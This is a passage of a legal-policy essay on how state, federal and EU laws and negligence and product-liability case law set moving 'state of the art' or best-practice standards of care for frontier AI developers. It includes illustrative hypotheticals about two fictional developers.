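The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the governor signed in December 2025, came closer to a moving standard. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says developers had to review their safety protocols every year and account for changes in industry best practices. According to ARI's paper, the bill also required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have considered whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, regardless of what the developer had promised.

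In March 2026, before that version took effect, New York replaced it. The text of the New York State Legislature's bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and follows California's law almost word for word. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that "describes in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, including "industry consensus best practices". Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed law, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lists the same item. The yearly review remains, but its text no longer mentions best practice, and the new version drops the general duty to have reasonable safeguards.

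New York's "in detail" still improves on California's wording, because a framework that merely mentions a committee would be easier to challenge. The Act expressly makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

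Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that authority is broad enough, the office might make the law's benchmark more definite by specifying what a detailed account of best practices has to contain. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

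### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would copy California's design and add a federal regulator. Under the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)), a large developer would have to publish and follow a framework describing how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them at least once a year.

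Those minimums could require developers to match industry best practice, not just describe their approach to it. The Under Secretary might, for example, require every framework to provide for expert testing of biological risks once such testing is widely accepted. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, says the bill requires frameworks to conform to the minimums. But section 4 of the July text, which requires developers to publish a framework, doesn't mention the minimums, and its penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to violations of that section. A developer could therefore argue that the penalty doesn't cover a framework that falls short of the minimums.

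Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequacy as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test doesn't require a comparison with other developers or include the price of safeguards. Because it weighs risk against benefits, a very useful model could be allowed to carry more risk.

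Here the moving standard applies to the verifier. To get a licence, it must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier model development, and it loses the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this arrangement to detailed technical standards in the statute because it stays flexible as best practices change. It gives verifiers a commercial reason to keep up with the frontier, but it also requires the regulator to recognise when a method has become obsolete, which may be as hard as recognising an obsolete safeguard.

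By early December 2026, Congress was considering a revised FRONTIER Act and two competing bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and would have government evaluators work inside the companies.

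Both rival proposals would move the decision from the developer to an official. In her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs objects that companies now "write their own rules". The outline still keeps part of California's method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, could require a company to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and then to keep to them. The agency could therefore compel a company to make a commitment, whereas in California the company largely chooses how much to promise.

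ARI (2026) proposes a compromise between these designs, in which developers keep publishing their own frameworks but the federal government holds each one to minimum standards. Whether those standards kept up with industry practice would depend on how often the government raised them.

### Recognised standards as a defence

A law can also reward firms for following a standard without requiring them to follow it. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 does this for data security. A business that writes and follows a security programme that "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework" has a defence if hackers steal its customers' personal data and the customers sue it for failing to take reasonable security measures. The defence covers tort claims, which are claims for harm that don't rest on a contract. A business without such a programme doesn't violate the Act, but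 a court may have to decide whether its security was reasonable.

The Ohio statute solves several problems that the AI laws leave open. It names the frameworks that count, including those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. When the publisher of a framework issues a final revision, businesses have a year to conform. Anyone can therefore find out whether and when the benchmark has changed. The statute explicitly makes the right scale of a programme depend partly on "the cost and availability of tools" and on the resources of the business. No agency enforces the standard, so it applies when a business raises it in court, where the business must prove that it complied.

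The drawback of this certainty is that better practice has no effect until a publisher adds it to the framework. If every careful company adopts a new protection in January and the publisher adds it three years later, a business without that protection can keep its defence in the meantime.

Texas has applied a similar idea to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 and enforced by the state's Attorney General, bans certain uses, such as systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can defend itself if it discovered its violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's risk profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. NIST published the profile in July 2024. The standard for this defence will keep up with the technology only if NIST or another body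 keeps revising its work.

Early versions of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, went further and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a private body designated by the state had certified them. Ohio's approach is hard to copy for frontier AI because Ohio's law relied on mature frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, such as evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A legal defence tied to a weak early standard would protect firms before anyone knew whether the standard worked.

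California and New York offer a much narrower safe harbour, which covers incident reporting but not safeguards. Their regulators may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in counts as complying with the state's reporting duty if it follows the federal rule, and also violates state law if it breaks that rule. The regulators must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

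The table compares the enacted laws with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law | Duty | Whose practice counts | Does cost count? | Who updates the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 8 | Take into account | Specialists in the field generally | Not mentioned | European standards bodies, in practice |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, on explanations | Explain as far as feasible | Nobody's; technical feasibility decides | Not mentioned | Researchers, with ministry guidance |
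| SB 53 | Describe, then follow own framework | Standards bodies and industry consensus, as the developer incorporates them | Left to the developer | The developer |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Describe in detail, then follow own framework | As in SB 53 | Left to the developer | The developer, subject to any state rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Describe, then follow own framework | Widely accepted national, international and industry practice | Not mentioned; verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its risk | The developer; the Under Secretary for the minimums |
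| Ohio's Data Protection Act | None; conformity is a defence | Publishers of named security frameworks | Yes | Those publishers, with a year to conform |
| Texas's AI Act, defence | None; conformity supports a defence | NIST or another recognised body | Not mentioned | NIST or that body |

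## Does following industry practice protect a firm when someone is harmed?

People harmed by an AI model can't sue under New York's RAISE Act, but they may still have a negligence claim, which lets people recover money from someone whose lack of reasonable care injured them. Reasonable care is a much older standard than any in the AI statutes, and it also moves, because what a careful person would do depends on what people know and can build at the time.

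A developer sued over harm will probably argue that it took the same precautions as its competitors. Courts have heard that defence from tug owners, doctors, knitting companies and asbestos manufacturers. They usually accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it. Custom protects doctors much more than manufacturers, and it may protect a firm that knows more than its competitors less than it protects them.

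### Two tugs without radios

The leading American case is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter, around midnight on the 8th in fair weather. A gale rose the next morning, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, found both barges unfit for the sea, so their owner was partly to blame. But the barges would probably have escaped the storm if the tugs' captains had known it was coming.

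The government had broadcast a forecast of strong easterly winds. Four other tugs heading north went into the breakwater that evening, partly because of the radio reports, according to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*. The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but these were private sets that the tugs' owner hadn't supplied and didn't check, and neither worked.

Whitney's case brief, *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces Hand's reasoning on custom. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left this to their crews. Yet an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave the barges a lot of protection. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but said courts must decide what care requires because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard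 will not excuse their omission".

That last remark went further than the case needed. Hand found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some didn't, although the trial judge had thought them almost universal on coastal tugs. So Hand could hold that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". This makes the decision a strong precedent against a company that lags behind its more careful rivals, but a weaker one against an entire industry that has done nothing. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows that courts have still cited the broader principle, including in Texas in 1997 and Vermont in 1998.

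In the earlier example of six developers, one paid biologists to test whether its model would help someone make a virus. If a terrorist used a competitor's model to make a virus, the victims could point to that testing as Hand pointed to the radios. If none of the six had done such testing, the victims would have to show that it was still worth doing.

### Putting numbers on care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) later proposed a way to decide that. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and lied about why. Hand had to decide whether the company in charge of the barge should have had someone on board.

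Hand's answer depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. In a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, the risk was high enough to require an attendant during working hours. The company therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

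Suppose Alder, the developer with the weak filter in the earlier example, could hire people to review every conversation that its software flags as a possible attempt to make a weapon. This would cost $4 million a year, and no competitor does it. Without reviewers, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model to start an outbreak that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, more than twice the cost of the reviewers, so Alder is negligent if it doesn't hire them, regardless of what its competitors do.

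This version assumes that reviewers would prevent every outbreak. A more careful version compares the cost of the reviewers with the reduction in expected loss. If reviewers would stop 80% of outbreaks, they would save $8 million a year, and Alder must still hire them. If they would stop only 30%, they would save $3 million, and Alder may do without them.

The probability of an outbreak matters just as much, and nobody knows how to measure it. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million and even perfect reviewers cost too much. Two honest experts could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten. The EU Code accepts "moderate" as an estimate of risk, which can't be used in this calculation because it isn't a number.

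*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether negligence should mean failing a cost-benefit test such as Hand's formula. It also warns against letting developers claim that they can accurately predict their models' benefits but not the harms. A court that accepted both claims would count large benefits on one side of the formula and no expected harm on the other.

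When the numbers are this uncertain, what other firms do becomes persuasive evidence again. If Birch already employs reviewers, Alder will find it hard to argue that the burden is unreasonable. If all six developers have tried reviewers and given up on them, a jury may reasonably suspect that using reviewers doesn't work. In the barge case, Hand also accepted that an attendant couldn't be a prisoner on the barge, and that if the custom of the harbour was to go ashore at night, that custom might be decisive.

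### Where custom comes close to deciding

English courts have long given doctors more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

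The UK Supreme Court confirmed this test in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist hadn't offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient, who had a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital and died. His family argued that the court should decide which treatments were reasonable alternatives that the doctor should have mentioned. The judges refused, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor's view that the drugs weren't a reasonable option for this patient. The test doesn't govern which risks of a treatment a doctor must disclose. Under the court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery*, that depends on what a reasonable patient would consider significant.

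The *Bolam* test is thus easy for a defendant to satisfy. A doctor only has to follow a practice that some responsible group of doctors also follows, even if the best hospitals and the majority do something else. If courts treated AI developers this way, the written exam might be acceptable because two of the six developers used it, even if the other four had all hired biologists.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may reject a body of professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube in his windpipe, and the boy's family lost. The judges expected courts to reject professional opinion only rarely. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*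 quotes their view that distinguished experts' opinions will show reasonableness in the "vast majority of cases".

An American court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease was rare at that age, and a young woman lost much of her sight. As Syfert records, the Washington Supreme Court held her doctors negligent as a matter of law, although they had followed their profession's standard practice. The court reasoned much as Hand had about the radios, because the test was cheap and harmless. The decision is famous largely because courts so seldom find doctors negligent when they have followed standard practice.

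AI developers have a weaker claim to this deference than doctors do, although they could argue that judges know even less about training a model than about treating heart disease. Doctors have licensing bodies and a duty to the patient in front of them, and a treatment that a doctor withholds may itself have been dangerous. When a developer omits a safeguard, it often saves money while strangers bear the risk. Courts would also have less reason to defer to professional opinion if it came only from the defendant and a few competitors.

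### What the better-informed employer owes

English cases on workplace injuries are closer to a frontier developer's situation, because the employers often knew about a danger before the law required them to act. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a worker died of cancer after years of contact with machine oil. The factory's doctor knew about the risk but didn't arrange warnings or regular examinations, and the court held the employer liable.

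The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) quotes Mr Justice Swanwick's test from *Stokes*. An employer may follow a general practice that has been used for a substantial time without mishap, unless it is "clearly bad" in light of common sense or newer knowledge. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns. An employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than average precautions. As in Hand's test, the employer must weigh the risk against the cost and likely effectiveness of the precautions.

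*Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) concerned shipyards that had been deafening their workers for generations. Employers had long regarded the damage as unavoidable. Mr Justice Mustill held that an employer isn't liable for such a risk until changes in knowledge, technology or social attitudes mean that employers can and should prevent it. For the shipyards, that date was 1963, when the government published advice on noise. Mustill said that industry practice influences the standard "although not decisively". He added that employers must keep up to date, but that courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

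*Baker* tested both judges' statements against an official code. The Department of Employment's 1972 code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, with a warning that this wouldn't remove all risk to people with sensitive hearing. Mrs Baker spent 18 years in a knitting factory exposed to about 85 decibels, which carries roughly a third of the sound energy of 90, and lost some of her hearing. The trial judge valued her injury at £5,000 but dismissed her claim.

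The UK Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge by three votes to two. An average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a consultation paper made the terms of a new European directive generally known. The employer then had about two years to provide ear protection, and was liable from 1 January 1990 if it had not. New noise regulations took effect on the same day, so negligence law did not require the average employer to act any earlier than the regulations did.

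The two dissenting judges would have made employers liable from the late 1970s. By 1976 employers could use published material to estimate the danger below 90 decibels, and ear protectors weren't very expensive. The code had also made clear that its limit didn't protect everyone. The dissent seems closer to *The T. J. Hooper*, since the whole industry was neglecting a cheap device. The majority gave more weight to the official status of the advice and to factory inspectors' focus on workplaces above the limit.

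The standard was supposed to change as knowledge improved, but it stayed at 90 decibels for well over a decade. In 1975 a government committee called that level "by no means ideal" and recommended reconsidering it regularly. Until the late 1980s, however, an employer with only average knowledge could avoid liability for negligence by following the standard.

The trial judge found that two of the companies in the case, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understood the danger by early 1983 and should have acted by 1985, five years before the average employer. In December 1982 someone at Pretty Polly had written a memorandum with a table showing that 10% of workers would suffer hearing damage after 40 years at 85 decibels, and that the risk disappeared only below about 80. Courtaulds had opposed a stricter European limit because of the cost, without claiming that the noise was harmless. The judge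 admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments worse than those that "wallow in relative ignorance".

Lord Mance, who wrote the leading judgment, would have removed this difference. He argued that extra care should create extra liability only when it produces new knowledge, and that these companies had merely drawn a different conclusion from published information. In his view, the trial judge was blaming them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson disagreed, reasoning that a company that has decided the official limit is no longer acceptable can't rely on having followed it as a defence. Lord Mance's view therefore had no majority, and the earlier date stood for the two companies.

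An AI developer's own tests usually produce the kind of new knowledge that even Lord Mance would count. If Alder's engineers find that attackers get past its filter 30 times in 100, Alder may be the only firm that knows, and it can't defend itself by citing a general practice that assumes such filters work. Being held to what its tests reveal could discourage a developer from testing at all. But *Stokes* also requires a firm to keep up with what others have learned, and a signatory of the EU Code has to test its filters anyway.

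Lord Dyson also listed circumstances in which following an official code might not protect a firm. The code might have low standards because interested parties lobbied heavily, cover a field where everyone had become apathetic, or have fallen behind science and technology. A court asked to accept an industry code on AI would therefore need to know who wrote it and when it was last revised. The noise code was accepted partly because an independent expert committee had prepared it.

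### State of the art as a defence

Unlike negligence, which concerns a firm's conduct, product liability concerns whether its product was defective, and in many systems the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. "State of the art" is therefore usually a defence that a manufacturer raises after an accident, rather than a level that a developer must reach, as it is in the EU Code. The defence protects manufacturers far more if the phrase means what firms usually do than if it means what scientists could have known.

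In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man fell from his motorboat when it hit a tree stump, and the boat circled back and killed him with its propeller. His family argued that the boat was defective because it had no kill switch to stop the engine when he fell out. The seller replied that such switches had barely reached the market when it sold the boat in 1973. The Texas Supreme Court distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which it defined as what was feasible given scientific knowledge, cost and the practicalities of production. The court allowed the seller's evidence because the evidence concerned feasibility, and it let the jury's verdict for the seller stand.

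The distinction is clear in theory, but a dissenting judge showed that it can be hard to apply. The switch was simple and used familiar technology, so it may have been missing from shops only because boat makers hadn't bothered to ask for one. A developer could make the boat seller's argument about a safeguard that nobody sells, and whether that argument succeeds should depend on whether a competent team could have built the safeguard at reasonable cost.

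Warnings raise a separate problem, because a manufacturer can't warn about a danger that nobody has discovered. *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973) concerned an insulation worker who developed asbestosis and cancer after more than 30 years of handling asbestos. The federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, which meant they had to follow the scientific literature and test their own products. A manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by showing that the rest of the industry was equally uninformed.

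New Jersey's highest court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products* (1982), refusing to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been unknowable. One of its reasons applies directly to moving standards. Knowledge about asbestos depended partly on how much the industry spent on safety research, although the companies had treated it as developing independently of them. If ignorance were a defence, a company could strengthen its position by not researching the risks. The court also wanted to avoid confusing trials about what science could have discovered decades earlier.

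Two years later, the same court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a girl's teeth. A manufacturer could again rely on the state of knowledge at the time, but it had to prove that information about the danger wasn't reasonably available or obtainable. This seems a sensible compromise, because holding a company liable for not warning of a danger it couldn't have known about does little to improve warnings, and the company is much better placed than an injured child to show what its researchers could have found out.

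The EU's highest court adopted a similarly demanding test in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The 1985 product liability directive excused producers if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Britain's version excused them if a producer of similar products couldn't be expected to discover it. The Commission objected that this let an industry's usual practices set the standard. The court held that the directive referred to the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, regardless of the industry's practices and safety standards. It dismissed the case because British courts could still read their statute that way.

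The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal, and whose work a European manufacturer couldn't reasonably be expected to know about. Tesauro also thought that a single credible warning could change the state of knowledge even if most scientists disagreed with it. On that view, the university's paper on virus testing would count as soon as it was accessible, but an unpublished result at a competitor's laboratory would not. That is a large exception in a field where companies do much of the research.

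### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software a product. Recital 13 treats a developer of software, including AI systems, as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). If another company builds that software into its own product, the developer may be liable as a component manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

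Only individuals can claim. They can do so for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company would have to sue under another law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including a list of factors that doesn't mention industry custom. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so people harmed by Alder's model couldn't win just by showing that Birch had a better filter. They could still use Birch's filter to help argue what safety the public was entitled to expect.

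A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A claimant might argue that the AI Act's Article 55 is such a requirement, which would bring its moving standard for evaluations into private lawsuits. Alder could reply that Article 55 regulates the provider's conduct rather than the safety of the product. No court has settled the point. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

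The directive keeps the defence based on scientific knowledge. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow the defect to be discovered, whether or not any manufacturer had looked for it. Following the EU Code wouldn't be enough by itself to establish this defence. A separate defence covers defects that result from compliance with legal requirements, but the code is voluntary and lets a developer choose its own filter, so a defect in that filter wouldn't result from a legal requirement.

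The defence also fails if the defect was discoverable, even if nobody could fix it. The English High Court took this view of the 1985 directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Suppliers had known that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but had no test that could identify the infected bags. The judge refused them the defence because the risk was known. AI developers are in a similar position with jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Everybody in the field knows they exist, so a developer could hardly claim that science couldn't have revealed the problem. It would have to argue instead that the public wasn't entitled to expect a model that resists them all.

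For software, the most important part of the directive may be the date courts use to assess what was known. The defence refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Control includes the ability to supply updates. If Alder releases a model in January 2027 and researchers publish a new attack in June 2028, Alder probably can't rely on what people knew at release, because it could still have updated the model. A recital refers only to the period of control, which weakens any argument Alder might make that the word "or" lets it choose the earlier date. Another provision makes manufacturers liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety, even if the defect appeared after release.

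This comes close to a continuing duty to follow the research, at least for models that people use through the developer's own servers. It is less clear how this applies to weights that anyone can download, since a developer can publish a safer version but can't make people use it. The defence may also vary between countries. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude it, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

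### What scholars expect for AI developers

American scholars mostly agree that existing law applies to AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that some form of liability almost certainly applies to at least some harms, though courts or legislatures have yet to settle the details. Scholars disagree more about whether industry standards will mainly help victims or developers.

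*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force. It reasons that American courts look for reasonable practice rather than common practice, so a victim could use NIST's risk management framework against a developer that ignored it. The paper relies on the tug case and says that sailing without a radio was common practice, although Hand found no settled custom. Its conclusion is plausible, but "already" is too strong, because a court may consider a voluntary standard and still decide that it requires too much or too little.

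*The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that standards will help developers as well. A developer could deny that it acted recklessly by showing that it followed a future NIST standard, ethics guides and professional advice. However, recklessness is more serious than negligence, so this evidence might defeat a claim of recklessness and still leave the developer liable for negligence. The paper also describes an emerging baseline of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), risk analysis and outside audits. A developer that doesn't do these things once most others do will have trouble explaining why.

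*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes the standard of a prudent expert, which expects more care from those with superior knowledge. It compares AI safety logs and risk assessments to the radios in the tug case and argues that their availability creates a duty to act on them. The English noise cases support this argument better than the tug case does. The tug owner lacked a radio that would have brought a warning, whereas a developer with an alarming log already has the warning, as Pretty Polly did with the memorandum.

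Demanding more of experts may discourage firms from developing expertise. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would hold a specialised agent, such as one built for medicine, to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents, even if these would be safer. The trial judge in *Baker* had the same worry about safety departments. One way to reduce this problem would be to hold a general-purpose agent to the specialist's standard whenever its developer promotes it for specialist work.

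Scholars also disagree about how far a developer should be responsible for other people's misuse of its model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would let a developer argue that a jailbreak broke the chain of causation, but only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. Kierans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for harm from misuse more broadly, comparing them to nuclear operators, who remain liable for what third parties do if security was inadequate. The new EU directive favours victims here, since a manufacturer's liability for a defective product isn't reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

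No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer can defend itself by pointing to industry practice. The closest American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached that question. A mother sued over the death of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but did not decide whether the design was defective or how it compared with competitors' designs.

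When a case does reach that question, both sides may struggle to prove what the industry's practice is. Kierans and colleagues complain that developers disclose little about their testing and safety measures. The EU directive lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant but not from its competitors, whose private test results might show whether the defendant was careful or "too slack".

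## How have courts read duties to use the best available technology?

In the accident cases, courts decided after somebody was hurt whether a firm should have had a better device. Statutes on nuclear power, air pollution and factory air impose the duty in advance, often by requiring the best technology available. That technology may exist in only one plant, or only in a laboratory. German law deals with this by distinguishing three grades of duty. American courts have focused on the evidence a regulator needs before it can demand more than most firms achieve.

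### Germany's three grades

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a type of nuclear reactor that produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of it sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A regional appeals court thought that parliament should have written more concrete criteria, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. That court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act and described three ways a statute can keep up with technical progress.

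| Grade | Whose opinion counts | Proof that the method works | If adequate protection doesn't exist yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | The majority of practitioners | Success in ordinary use | The duty goes no further than accepted methods |
| State of technology | Technical experts, even if most practitioners haven't accepted the method | Successful tests; ordinary use isn't necessary | The duty goes no further than what engineers can do |
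| State of science and technology | Scientists too, including outsiders with sound evidence | Well-tested scientific findings that the precaution is necessary | The authority must refuse the licence |

The lowest grade is the easiest to apply, because an official only has to find out what most practitioners think, but it lags behind new technology. The middle grade, which English translations often call "state of the art", avoids the lag, but officials and judges have to decide who is right when engineers disagree. The Atomic Energy Act used the highest grade, under which the necessary precautions depend on what scientists know about the danger. If engineers can't yet build a precaution that science shows to be necessary, the plant can't open.

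The legal scholar Peter Marburger is the main source for how much proof each grade requires. In *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981), he argues that even the highest grade excludes untested theories. If a reactor's safety could rest on a promising but unconfirmed idea, the strictest grade would leave more room for error than the two below it.

People who work with these grades sometimes confuse them. *Standardization and the state of the art*, published by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, describes the highest grade as what is technically feasible at present. In the judgment, however, the highest grade is the only one not limited to what is currently feasible.

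Birch's filter stops far more attacks than Alder's, but no other developer uses it, so the lowest grade would not require Alder to match it. Under the middle grade, Alder might have to match it once sound tests showed that it works. The highest grade could require more than either company has. If scientists established that a public model with expert knowledge of viruses is safe only when fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks succeed, neither company could get a licence for such a model, even though Birch has the best existing filter.

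The EU's AI rules don't use the German grades but can be compared with them. The "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 8 of the AI Act resembles the lowest grade. The Code of Practice's "state of the art" falls between the upper two, because it includes research but doesn't require signatories to do better than the best existing tests. The Code's closest equivalent to refusing a licence is its separate rule that a signatory may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

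EU machinery law is less strict. According to the official guide that KAN cites, a safety solution is state of the art if it is the most effective one, is generally available on the market, and is reasonably priced given the price of the machinery and the seriousness of the harm. Manufacturers needn't use solutions that are still in development. Birch's filter would fail this test because Birch doesn't sell it.

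### Why the court accepted open wording

German constitutional law requires parliament to make the essential decisions itself and to write statutes precisely enough. The Federal Constitutional Court found that parliament had made the essential decision when it permitted nuclear power and set the conditions for a licence. How precise the details had to be depended on the subject. Parliament would have had to keep rewriting detailed rules on reactor safety, and rigid rules could hold back both technology and protection. The court therefore saw the statute's open wording as "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", because a new discovery about a danger would increase the required precautions without an amendment.

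The court acknowledged that this moves work from parliament to officials and judges, who have to make up for a "regulatory deficit". It accepted some legal uncertainty where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule, and it expected the uncertainty to shrink as authorities and courts decided cases. Parliament still had to reconsider its original decision if unforeseen developments called it into question.

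Marburger reports that critics thought officials and courts weren't capable of applying such standards, and that companies couldn't plan large investments without knowing what the law would require. The critics wanted binding technical regulations, or expert committees whose results would have the force of law. Marburger took the worry seriously and pointed to a new chemicals statute that used several different formulas of this kind. A statement that a concrete ceiling meets recognised rules is little help to an engineer who has to check it, because the engineer needs to know how thick the ceiling is and how much steel it contains.

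Much of the court's reasoning depended on the licence. An authority examined each reactor before it ran, so someone other than the operator decided what the open-ended wording required. The EU has no such prior examination for AI models, so each signatory of the Code decides for itself what the wording requires, and the AI Office may review that decision later.

### How far ahead of practice a regulator may go

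American pollution statutes often apply the moving standard to the regulator. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to identify the best "adequately demonstrated" system for reducing a new plant's emissions, taking cost into account, and set a limit that plants could achieve with it. Companies therefore faced a fixed limit that changed only when EPA revised it, and their lawsuits were about how much proof EPA needed before setting it.

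In 1971 EPA limited dust from the kilns of new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed in. The manufacturers argued that a limit could be "adequately demonstrated" only if an existing plant could meet it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), saying that the Clean Air Act concerned what could fairly be projected for future plants rather than the present state of the art. The court also cited a Senate report that didn't require technology to be in "actual routine use somewhere". But a House report excluded "purely theoretical or experimental" methods, and EPA couldn't rely on a "crystal ball".

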